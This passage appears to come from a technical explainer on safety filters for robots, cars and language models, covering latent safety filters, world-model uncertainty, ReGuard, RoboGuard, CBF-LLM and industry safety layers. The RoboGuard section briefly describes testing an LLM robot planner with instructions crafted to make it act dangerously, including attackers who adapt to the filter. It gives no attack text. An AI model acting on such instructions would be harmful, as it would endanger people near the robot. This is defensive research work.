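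*Safe Perception* (2022) found that a learned detector for lidar, a laser range scanner, can miss prominent objects in plain view if its training data contained nothing similar. Adding a rule-based check of the lidar data eliminated most of the misses, with a false alarm rate below 2 per cent. The check doesn't depend on training examples, so it can flag objects that the detector never learned to recognise.

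*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) replaces the fixed list of objects with a running estimate of how many objects there are and where they are. This lets the filter handle false alarms and objects that appear or disappear. The filter was tested on an underwater robot with sonar in a tank. Such a filter still cannot react to an object that is never detected.

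### How a latent safety filter works

The spill classifier described earlier is one part of a latent safety filter, which Nakamura and colleagues built to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. Nobody has equations for how a soft bag and its contents move, so the team trained every part of the filter on recordings.

The first part is the encoder, which turns camera images into a latent z. For the bag, the encoder is an existing image model that divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers.

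The second part is a world model f, which predicts the next latent from recent latents and an action. It was trained on 1,300 recordings of the arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of these, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled some sweets in the other 150. The recordings need to include spills because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict.

The third part is the failure classifier g, which outputs a negative number for latents that show a failure and a positive one for the rest. The researchers labelled the images by hand. The classifier detects a spill only once the sweets are on the table, which is too late to prevent it.

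The filter therefore also needs a safety value V that turns negative as soon as a spill becomes unavoidable, for example just after the arm has yanked up the closed end of the bag. The rule for V is the one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the world model in place of the equations of motion:

V(z) = min{ g(z), max_u V(f(z, u)) }.

A latent with tens of thousands of numbers has too many dimensions for a grid, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. One network learns to estimate V, and another learns the fallback, the action that leads to the highest value. Both learn entirely from futures predicted by the world model, called imagined futures, so the training causes no further spills. In a simpler experiment with a car, each imagined future started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the data.

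At runtime, the parts form a switching filter. Fifteen times a second, the software encodes the current images, predicts the latent that the planner's action would lead to, and looks up that latent's value. The robot carries out the planner's action if the value is above a small threshold, and the fallback otherwise.

Unlike the reachability calculation described earlier, this calculation does not include a worst-case disturbance. If the world model predicts several possible outcomes, the rule uses their average value. The theorem that guarantees a filter's safety with any planner also requires a monitor that never approves an unrecoverable state, and a learned value function is not guaranteed to meet that requirement. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee because of errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function.

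### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

In the car experiment, a simulated car moves at a constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. The states from which a perfect filter could keep it safe are known, and Nakamura and colleagues started the car in 250 of them. Their image-based fallback succeeded in 240, and a fallback trained in the same way on the exact state succeeded in 246. Working from images therefore lowered the success rate only slightly in this case, where the image shows everything that matters.

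They then removed all right turns from the training data. The filter now classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error made the filter too cautious, but gaps in the data don't always have that effect.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a collision check would have been useless. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent, and all other runs succeeded.

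For the bag of sweets, the researchers deliberately trained a poor diffusion planner on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With an open bag, this planner spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4 runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained planner, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

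The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of a different brand, made of stiffer, papery material. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder produces similar latents for bags that look alike, but the world model has learned only how the original bag moves. A filter's output can therefore look normal for an object that resembles the training object but behaves differently.

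### Preventing the spill without stopping the task

Another weakness of the switching filter is that it can prevent failures by stalling the robot, which leaves the task unfinished. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) measured this on the same task, with 20 runs of a diffusion planner from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the planner spilled sweets in 62 per cent of runs and lifted the bag safely in 38 per cent. With a switching filter, it never spilled any, but the share of safe lifts stayed at 38 per cent because in all the other runs the arm stalled and never lifted the bag.

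They replaced it with an optimising filter that uses the safety value as a barrier function. Apart from a small allowance for errors, the filter accepts an action u if

V(f(z, u)) ≥ c · max_a V(f(z, a)),

where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.85, an action must keep at least 85 per cent of the best value any action could achieve. If the safest action has a value of 0.4, the filter accepts anything with a value of at least 0.34 and picks the action closest to the planner's.

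A learned world model isn't linear in the action, so the filter can't use a quadratic program. Instead, it samples thousands of candidate actions around both the planner's action and the fallback, and scores them with a network that estimates V(f(z, u)) directly. Scoring 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model for each candidate would be far too slow, and with only 50 candidates it ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

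The old value function didn't work in this filter because it was learned from a classifier whose output jumps almost straight from safe to unsafe. It therefore rated nearly all actions as equally safe until the last moment, which gave the filter no basis for choosing between them. A penalty added during training makes the classifier's output change steadily between examples of safety and failure. In a simulated driving test, this cut the largest single-step jump by 86 per cent without any extra labels.

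They also prove that the slope of the value function V is at most a fixed multiple of the slope of the classifier's output, under a condition on how fast nearby states can move apart. This upper bound shows that a smooth classifier is enough to make V smooth, although they read it as showing that a smooth classifier is necessary. The evidence that a steep classifier causes trouble comes from the experiments.

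The training data also caused a problem. The value network had learned mainly from the fallback's actions, and the fallback might never grasp the bag, so the network's estimates were poor for the actions the planner was likely to propose. The researchers fixed this by taking half of the imagined futures from a task-oriented planner. Without this change, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in a fifth of the trials in which it replayed an unsafe lift.

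With both changes, the filter raised the share of safe lifts to 80 per cent by guiding the arm to a safer grasp instead of holding it still. There were again no spills in 60 runs, but with so few runs the true spill rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. The arm stalled in 60 per cent of runs from one of the starting positions, partly because the corrections led to states outside the planner's training data. The second change makes the filter less independent of the planner, since the filter's value estimates are most reliable for planners like the one it was trained with.

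### Imagined escapes

A world model can be badly wrong about situations that its training data don't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car whose training data contain no examples of entering a forbidden region. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the region as harmless.

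The filter has to check whether the step from one latent to the next, including the action, resembles the training data. Checking only the predicted latent isn't enough, because the false prediction also resembles scenes from training. In the car test, a filter with that narrower check detected only 56 per cent of the unsafe states.

Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent from the current one and the action. The networks start from different random parameters, so they tend to agree where there are plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. Each network also estimates how random the outcome is. UNISafe subtracts this randomness from the total spread of the predictions, and what remains is the uncertainty w that comes from a lack of data. The filter then replaces the classifier's output with

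min{ g(z), κ(w̄ − w) },

where w̄ is a threshold and κ a scaling factor. An unfamiliar step now counts as a failure in its own right, and the value function learns to avoid actions that lead to one. In the car test, this filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on recordings held out from training. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but not how often it fails to flag dangerous ones, since nobody has a representative sample of situations missing from the data.

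In their main test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
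| UNISafe without subtracting randomness | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but still failed in one run in five, and it intervened about five times as often as the plain latent filter. The last row shows why UNISafe separates ignorance from randomness. A filter that avoids all unpredictable steps fails slightly less often but leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

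UNISafe helped a person play Jenga by remote control with a real robot arm. It also lowered the failure rate when the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had fallen. The method assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks could not recognise the problem from the camera images. They all predicted the normal speed, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold, and the car with UNISafe hit an obstacle.

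Cao and Bansal measure the world model's prediction error directly. At every step, their filter compares the latent the world model predicted with the latent the encoder produces from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent, finds the latent with the lowest safety value within that radius, and bases its decision on that value. When predictions are good, the radius is small and the filter behaves like a plain latent filter. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

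The radius is a percentile of the errors recorded so far. In the tests with a robot arm, the filter starts at the 80th percentile. It raises the percentile by four points after each step in which the error exceeded the radius, and lowers it by one point after each step in which it did not. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, with the cap calibrated on earlier recordings, which keeps the search from reaching latents that correspond to nothing real.

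They prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. With their settings for a simulated arm, the bound on the share of such steps in a run of T steps is

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T,

which holds with 95 per cent probability if the run resembles the calibration recordings. For a run of 100 steps this comes to 47 per cent, so the error could exceed the radius almost half the time. The theorem also concerns the size of the errors, not whether the robot stays safe, and Cao and Bansal don't present it as a safety guarantee.

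The experimental results are stronger. In the simulation, the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the time between steps, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Their filter completed the most tasks and failed far less often than a plain latent filter. They also had a real arm repeat failed attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many misses as the best competing filter.

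The method can respond only after an error occurs, so, like the estimators in the previous section, it would react too late for the car on the wet road. The search also roughly doubles the computing time, to about 40 milliseconds per step.

### Hazards that the camera doesn't show

All these methods assume that the latent contains the information that determines safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this assumption on two tasks where it may not hold.

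In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter using both an ordinary and a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter using only the ordinary camera left it on the hotplate in 85 per cent of trials. The researchers estimated that ordinary images removed about 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while thermal images removed 80 per cent.

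Developers could easily overlook this problem. A classifier working from the ordinary images was right 87 per cent of the time, but its accuracy was only 63 per cent when the researchers gave equal weight to safe and overheated wax. The wax was below the limit in most of the images, so a classifier can score well on the unweighted measure by nearly always answering "safe".

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle contains rice beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

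Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each task. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict thermal images as well, although the filter received only ordinary ones. The resulting fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials, because the model had learned that lifting cools the wax. The filter still couldn't determine the wax's temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

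For the bottle, conformal calibration set the predicted spill probability above which the filter blocks a pour. This threshold was 2 per cent for the camera-only filter and 24 per cent for the one with touch. Both then allowed 14 per cent of pours from a full bottle, close to the target of 12 per cent. From an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent of pours, while the camera-only filter allowed 18 per cent because it could barely distinguish an empty bottle from a full one.

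### States that the encoder merges

The same thing can happen when the camera does show the hazard but the encoder discards it. A world model's encoder, trained to make the next latent predictable, can leave out information that matters for safety and still meet that objective. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that nothing downstream of the encoder can make up for the missing information.

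The proof takes two lines. Let E(x) be the latent that the encoder produces in state x, and let r(z, u) be the filter's decision about action u. If E(x) = E(x′), then

r(E(x), u) = r(E(x′), u) for every action u.

If states x and x′ have the same latent, and action u is safe in x but dangerous in x′, the filter must either refuse a safe action or accept a dangerous one. This holds for every function r, so a better classifier, a stricter threshold or an extra monitor on the same latent can't avoid both errors. A second encoder can recover information that the first discarded from the image, but no encoder can distinguish two states that produce the same image.

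The world model's prediction error doesn't reveal the problem either. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) examines 60 encoders trained for a task in which a cart must stay on a track, and measures how much safety can differ between states that an encoder maps to the same latent. By this measure, a useful safety bound was possible for 29 of the 30 encoders whose training included predicting safety, and for none of the 29 working encoders whose training did not. The world model's prediction error did not distinguish the encoders that allowed a useful bound from those that didn't. A filter like Cao and Bansal's could therefore report tiny errors even when the latent omits the hazard, because the model can still predict the remaining information accurately.

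#### The overlap measure

Two recorded images almost never produce the same latent, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. They then measure the fraction of safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one, which they call the overlap.

Suppose the recordings contain 100 safe actions in three cells. The first cell holds 50 safe actions and no dangerous ones, the second holds 30 safe and 2 dangerous, and the third holds 20 safe and 18 dangerous. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block every recorded dangerous action only by refusing every action in the second and third cells, including 50 safe ones. The overlap is therefore 50 per cent. A real filter can distinguish between actions within a cell, so the overlap is useful for comparing encoders but does not limit every filter.

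Mootz and colleagues used it to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and a block sits in a different place in each episode. Sensors give the ball's position and speed, but only the camera images show the block. The filter's fallback is to brake. Mootz and colleagues count an action as a hazard if it leads to contact with the block or a wall, including while the ball brakes afterwards.

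The first filter uses the planner's own latent, from a world model trained without safety labels. The second uses a latent from a world model also trained to predict those labels. The third uses a separate encoder that is trained only on the safety labels and produces just 20 numbers. All three use the same kind of small classifier, and conformal calibration sets each one to accept no more than about 2 per cent of hazards.

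| Filter's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Latent trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |
| Exact state | – | 26% | – | 74% | 3% |

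The filter on the planner's latent met its target, accepting 1.8 per cent of all hazards, but it accepted 15 per cent of those caused by the block. Conformal calibration controls only the average rate across all hazards, and most hazards in the recordings involved walls. The same filter would miss its target in a maze with more blocks.

To confirm that the block was missing from the latent, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly for both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs, compared with 10 per cent for the one trained with safety labels. Adding safety labels to the world model's training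 had worked well for the cart but changed little here, so developers can't assume that it will keep information about a particular hazard in the latent.

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. This filter allowed more wall collisions than the other filters, which often avoided them by stopping the ball permanently. It also refused fewer safe actions than the filter given the exact state. The exact state contains all the relevant information, so this difference must come from how well each classifier learned its task. A low overlap therefore helps, but it doesn't determine how many safe actions a filter refuses.

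The results come from one maze and one world model, and the overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent cells, it falls to 37 per cent for the separate encoder and to about 85 per cent for the planner's latent. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2 per cent limit doesn't apply to the planner's actions. They leave that extension to future work.

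## Filtering the decisions of language models

The filters described so far check numerical actions, such as an acceleration or a gripper movement. A language model that plans for a robot or car outputs words instead, such as "steer left", which other software translates into motion.

Engineers can put the filter after this translation. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a barrier-function filter that adjusts the model's commands just before they reach the motors. The guarantee is then the same as for any other planner. But such a filter can change only the movement, so it can't replace "go through the kitchen" with "go round by the hall", and it doesn't apply when the output is a purchase or a piece of advice.

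An optimising filter looks for the permitted action closest to the planner's. It can't search this way among verbal commands such as "steer left", because they are discrete and have no gradient to follow toward a safer command. The simplest filters for words therefore switch between whole actions. The state may also be a written description of the scene, in which case the filter has to judge safety from text.

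### Why refusing can be dangerous

Most safeguards for language models classify an output and block it if it looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't suit a model that acts in the world, where harm depends on what happens over many steps rather than on the wording. "Steer straight" is harmless on an empty road but disastrous just in front of a wall. Refusing to act can also cause harm when the model is driving a car, so the safeguard needs a fallback, which they call a recovery policy.

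Timing matters in their driving test because the simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s and cannot brake. Every half second the planner chooses left, straight or right, so each choice commits the car to 5 metres of travel. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and the round obstacles have a radius of 10 metres.

Suppose the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle. Its turning circle clears the obstacle only if the centres of the two circles are at least 12 + 10 = 22 metres apart. The car must therefore start to turn while the obstacle's centre is still at least

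√(22² − 12²) ≈ 18.4 metres

ahead, which puts the car 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge. A check that asks only whether the next action causes a collision reacts at 5 metres, when no steering can help. A filter that looks further ahead has to reject "straight" as soon as the car is within about 13.4 metres, because another 5 metres would take it past the last point where it can turn away.

### How ReGuard learns to judge and recover

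Pandya and colleagues' filter, ReGuard, is itself a small language model with about a billion parameters. Its input is a text description of the car's heading and its distances from the obstacles, the road edges and the goal. The model's internal representation of this text serves as the latent, much as an encoded image does in a latent safety filter.

A language model normally gives every possible next token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. ReGuard's training turns these scores into safety values. The model tries an answer, the simulator moves the car, and the software measures the margin g in the new state, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Training then moves the answer's score towards

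(1 − λ)g + λ min{g, best score in the new state},

where λ is 0.99. This is almost the rule from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The small extra weight on the present margin makes the calculation suitable for standard reinforcement learning algorithms. If an action leaves the car 3 metres clear but even the best continuation takes it 1 metre into an obstacle, the score is 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96, and the filter rejects the action. For the driving test, the researchers extended the rule so that a good score also requires reaching the end of the track.

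The same scores provide both parts of a switching filter. The monitor's output is the score of the planner's action, and the fallback is the answer with the highest score.

Training of this kind can easily make a language model produce gibberish. The usual remedy, a penalty for departing from the original model, would shift the scores so that zero no longer separated safe actions from unsafe ones. The researchers instead restricted the choice to the tokens to which the original model assigned the highest probabilities. Training for the driving test took 66 hours on one graphics card.

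### How well ReGuard drives and judges

In the first test, ReGuard chose every action itself. It reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed, by hitting an obstacle or leaving the road, in 18.8 per cent. A filter trained on the exact state reached the goal in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. General-purpose models without this training reached the goal in 22 to 40 per cent of runs, but they date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

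ReGuard's monitor misses many unsafe actions, which is a serious weakness. Pandya and colleagues checked whether ReGuard's own fallback could still keep the car safe after each proposed action. When it could not, the monitor recognised the action as unsafe only 56 per cent of the time. The monitor wrongly rejected only about 1 per cent of the actions from which the best available recovery policy could have kept the car safe.

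The monitor overestimates what the fallback can do. It classifies states as recoverable almost exactly as the filter given the exact state does, but these classifications assume an ideal driver, while the safety-filter theorem depends on what the actual fallback can do. Engineers could reduce the error by requiring a score well above zero, though this would cause more false refusals. Where they have a model of the car's motion, they could also simulate the fallback before approving each action, as model predictive shielding does.

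### Blocking compared with recovering

In the second test, three language models of different sizes drove the car, and the same ReGuard filter guarded each of them without retraining. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a block-only filter based on LlamaGuard, a classifier designed to screen chatbot conversations. They trained their version of LlamaGuard on 200,000 driving examples, labelled by whether the next step led to failure. This filter ended the simulation when it detected danger.

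The block-only filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation before the car crashed, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The planners reached the goal no more often with this filter than without one. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three planners.

The researchers also paired the block-only classifier with separate recovery policies. The best of these, trained on the exact-state filter's answers, reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove alone, a better result than ReGuard's. It made little difference as a fallback for the classifier, which had learned to recognise only immediate failures. By the time the classifier switched to the fallback, the car no longer had room to turn.

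Pandya and colleagues chose driving because they could compute a nearly ideal filter for comparison, and they say they are not proposing that language models drive cars. ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and its training requires a simulator that reliably reports harm, which many other tasks lack.

### Advice to a driver and online shopping

In another test, ReGuard gave written advice to a second language model acting as a driver. As a filter, it gave advice only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The driver reached the goal in 44.9 per cent of runs without advice and 64.2 per cent with it, and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver that followed only urgent-sounding advice, success rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent.

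However, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice in its prompt, so the test shows that it could phrase advice persuasively but not whether it could work out what to advise. ReGuard also intervened in 62 to 72 per cent of steps, and a human driver who heard warnings that often might well start ignoring them.

The online shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. ReGuard had to bring each cart below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. It succeeded with seven carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also succeeded with seven without special training. A difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped. In a real shop, a simple rule that blocked checkout above $50 would also protect the budget, because an unfinished purchase usually does no harm.

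### Checking a robot's plan against rules

Refusing a plan is also reasonable for a slow robot that can safely stand still. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a filter for a wheeled robot. The robot's planner is a language model that writes sequences of commands such as "go to region 1" and "inspect the chair". RoboGuard checks the whole sequence before the robot carries it out.

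The designer first writes general rules, such as not harming anyone and keeping out of hazardous areas. A second language model applies these rules to the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and the paths between them. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious instruction can't influence it directly. It outputs constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. If the map shows a chemical spill in region 2, for example, a constraint might be "never go to region 2".

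Conventional software then translates the plan into the same notation and checks, command by command, whether the plan satisfies every constraint. If it does, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, the software replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already used this logic to constrain language-model planners. Earlier systems typically needed a person to list the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues' main addition is a language model that derives them from the scene.

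In simulation, RoboGuard was tested with instructions designed to make the planner behave dangerously. It cut the share of attempts in which the robot carried out an unsafe plan from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. The share rose to 5.2 per cent when testers could see the filter's internal state and adapt to it. On a real robot, the filter stopped every unsafe plan in a test with 35 harmful requests.

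Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the constraints whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee resembles that of a safety filter for motion, but it covers only the constraints that the second language model wrote. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon. When the model did not reason step by step before writing the constraints, the share of unsafe plans in one set of environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

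The map also has to be accurate. In one run on the real robot, the map at first contained no people, so RoboGuard produced no constraint about them. It added one after the robot detected a person. The logic leaves out speed and stopping distance, so a plan that passes the check still needs a separate filter on the robot's motion.

### Applying the same mathematics to text

Some researchers have applied safety filters to the text a language model writes, with no vehicle or robot involved. In *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The dynamics are trivial, since each step just adds the token to the text. The barrier function h is the text's "positive" score from a sentiment classifier minus the higher of its "neutral" and "negative" scores.

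The filter permits a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − α)h(text so far),

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3 and a current value of 0.5, the new value must be at least 0.35. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that this changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

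The same induction shows that h never becomes negative if it starts non-negative and a permitted token always exists. The proof doesn't depend on an uncertain model of motion, because adding a token to a text has an exactly known result.

The weak part is the failure set. For the car, a gap below zero is a collision, which anyone can check, but for text, h is only a classifier's estimate of whether the text is acceptable. The proof therefore guarantees a good score, not acceptable text. Miyaoka and Inoue point out that their classifier was trained on complete texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a", but the filter relies on its scores for unfinished sentences at almost every step.

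*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) adapts reachability to language models. Its method, BRT-Align, trains a network to predict the worst score that the text will reach if nobody intervenes. When the prediction is bad, the software tries small random changes to the model's internal representation and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome.

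| | Braking car | CBF-LLM | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Gap and speed | Text so far | Internal representation of the latest token |
| Action | Acceleration | Next token | Small change to that representation |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | Adding the token to the text | The language model, always picking the likeliest token |
| Failure set | Gap below zero | Text that a classifier does not rate as positive | Text that a classifier rates as offensive |

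BRT-Align loses more of the safety guarantee than CBF-LLM does. The network approximates the safety value, and nothing ensures that any of the random changes will help. The state also leaves out most of what the language model stores about the earlier text. The method assumes that the model always picks the most likely token, but chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random.

On Llama 2, an older open model, the monitor flagged 98 per cent of responses that would turn out offensive, but also a quarter of the acceptable ones. Karnik and Bansal report that it typically gave seven to ten tokens' warning. Across five models, steering made 54 to 85 per cent of the otherwise offensive responses acceptable. The same classifier defined the failure set and scored these results, so they don't show whether people would agree with its labels.

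Steering also made some responses less coherent. One steered response asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

Later work has strengthened the mathematics but has not solved the problem of the classifier. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a proof that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a valid barrier function for almost every choice of a language model's weights, provided the filter can control one extra token at the start. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result and lets the filter change the first token's representation by any amount, whereas a robot's motors and brakes can change its motion only by limited amounts.

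Singh and colleagues add a margin to keep the score well clear of the threshold. Their proof covers an idealised language model that changes continuously, and they explicitly do not claim that it holds for a deployed one. In simulations of a model with two tokens, the score came inside the margin in 1.3 per cent of 150 trials but never crossed the threshold. They suspect the cause was updating the filter at intervals instead of continuously.

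*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns barrier functions from examples of safe and unsafe responses and uses them to correct the language model's internal state. The paper states that its guarantee depends on whether these functions capture the intended meaning of safety.

A filter can undo a language model's text, but not a car's motion. *RBCBF* describes a filter that goes back to an earlier point in the text and continues differently. This works only until a person has read the text or other software has acted on it.

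## Safety layers in road vehicles and working robots

Developers of driverless cars publish far less about their safety layers than researchers do about prototypes. They usually say what a layer checks but not what its fallback is, how it predicts motion or how often it intervenes. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell what the layer guarantees. Factory robots are easier to assess because their makers follow published standards, which include a formula for the distance a robot must keep from people.

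### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a generative planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model that generates trajectories for the car from camera, lidar and radar data. Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce the large model's behaviour and runs them on the vehicle, where a separate layer verifies their trajectories.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a safety layer that checks every trajectory the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls the layer independent but also "AI-based", and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

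How much the learned parts weaken the safety layer depends on their role. If a formula calculates whether the car could still stop, and a network can only reject additional trajectories, the network's mistakes can block safe trajectories but can't let through one that the formula rejects. If the formula instead relies on a network's forecast of what other drivers will do, a mistaken forecast can let a dangerous trajectory through. Waymo's description is consistent with either design.

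It is also unclear whether the layer has its own perception. The large model produces both trajectories and signals for validating them, and Waymo says the model's explicit list of objects helps with safety checks on the vehicle. This suggests the layer relies at least partly on the planner's perception and could share its errors, like the trajectory scorers described earlier.

Neither description specifies what the car does after rejecting a trajectory. It might brake, pull over or try another of the planner's trajectories, and these options carry very different risks on a motorway.

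### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes two systems that run in parallel. One is an end-to-end model, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. The other is a "classical safety stack", conventional software with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning.

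NVIDIA pairs its learned driving model, Alpamayo, with a classical stack whose decisions engineers can trace. In a talk transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that Alpamayo is very skilled but that nobody can know it is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever", so NVIDIA spent six or seven years building the second stack. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it has high confidence that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, and otherwise switches to the classical stack. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) also shows the car following either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

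This is a switching filter like the Simplex architecture, but its fallback is a complete driving system, which can continue the journey instead of stopping in a traffic lane. That fallback is much harder to prove safe than a braking manoeuvre because it has to perceive the road and predict other people's behaviour.

The evaluator's criterion matters even more, and Huang describes it in terms of confidence, whereas the safety-filter theorem requires the monitor to check recoverability. A learned model can be confident and wrong, or unsure on an empty road where any reasonable action would be safe. NVIDIA may well check recoverability too, but these descriptions don't give the evaluator's rule or how often it switches. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" for Alpamayo without explaining them.

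Safety Force Field, an older NVIDIA design, is closer to a standard safety filter. According to Ng in *DRIVE Labs*, it checks the controls chosen by a human driver or by driving software, and vetoes and corrects unsafe ones. Kani doesn't mention it when describing the CLA.

The CLA's driver is also a safeguard. NVIDIA describes its system as "Level 2++", a marketing term for advanced driver assistance that the driver must supervise, so the car's safety record will depend partly on its drivers. The car earned the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety rating programme, but those tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, not the switch between the two stacks.

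### Separate perception at Mobileye and Zoox

Mobileye, which developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, also combines several systems to reduce errors. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, a car can follow the majority of three systems. This doesn't work for questions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs. For those, Mobileye uses a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The guardian checks whether the primary's answer is valid, and if it isn't, the car uses the fallback's answer.

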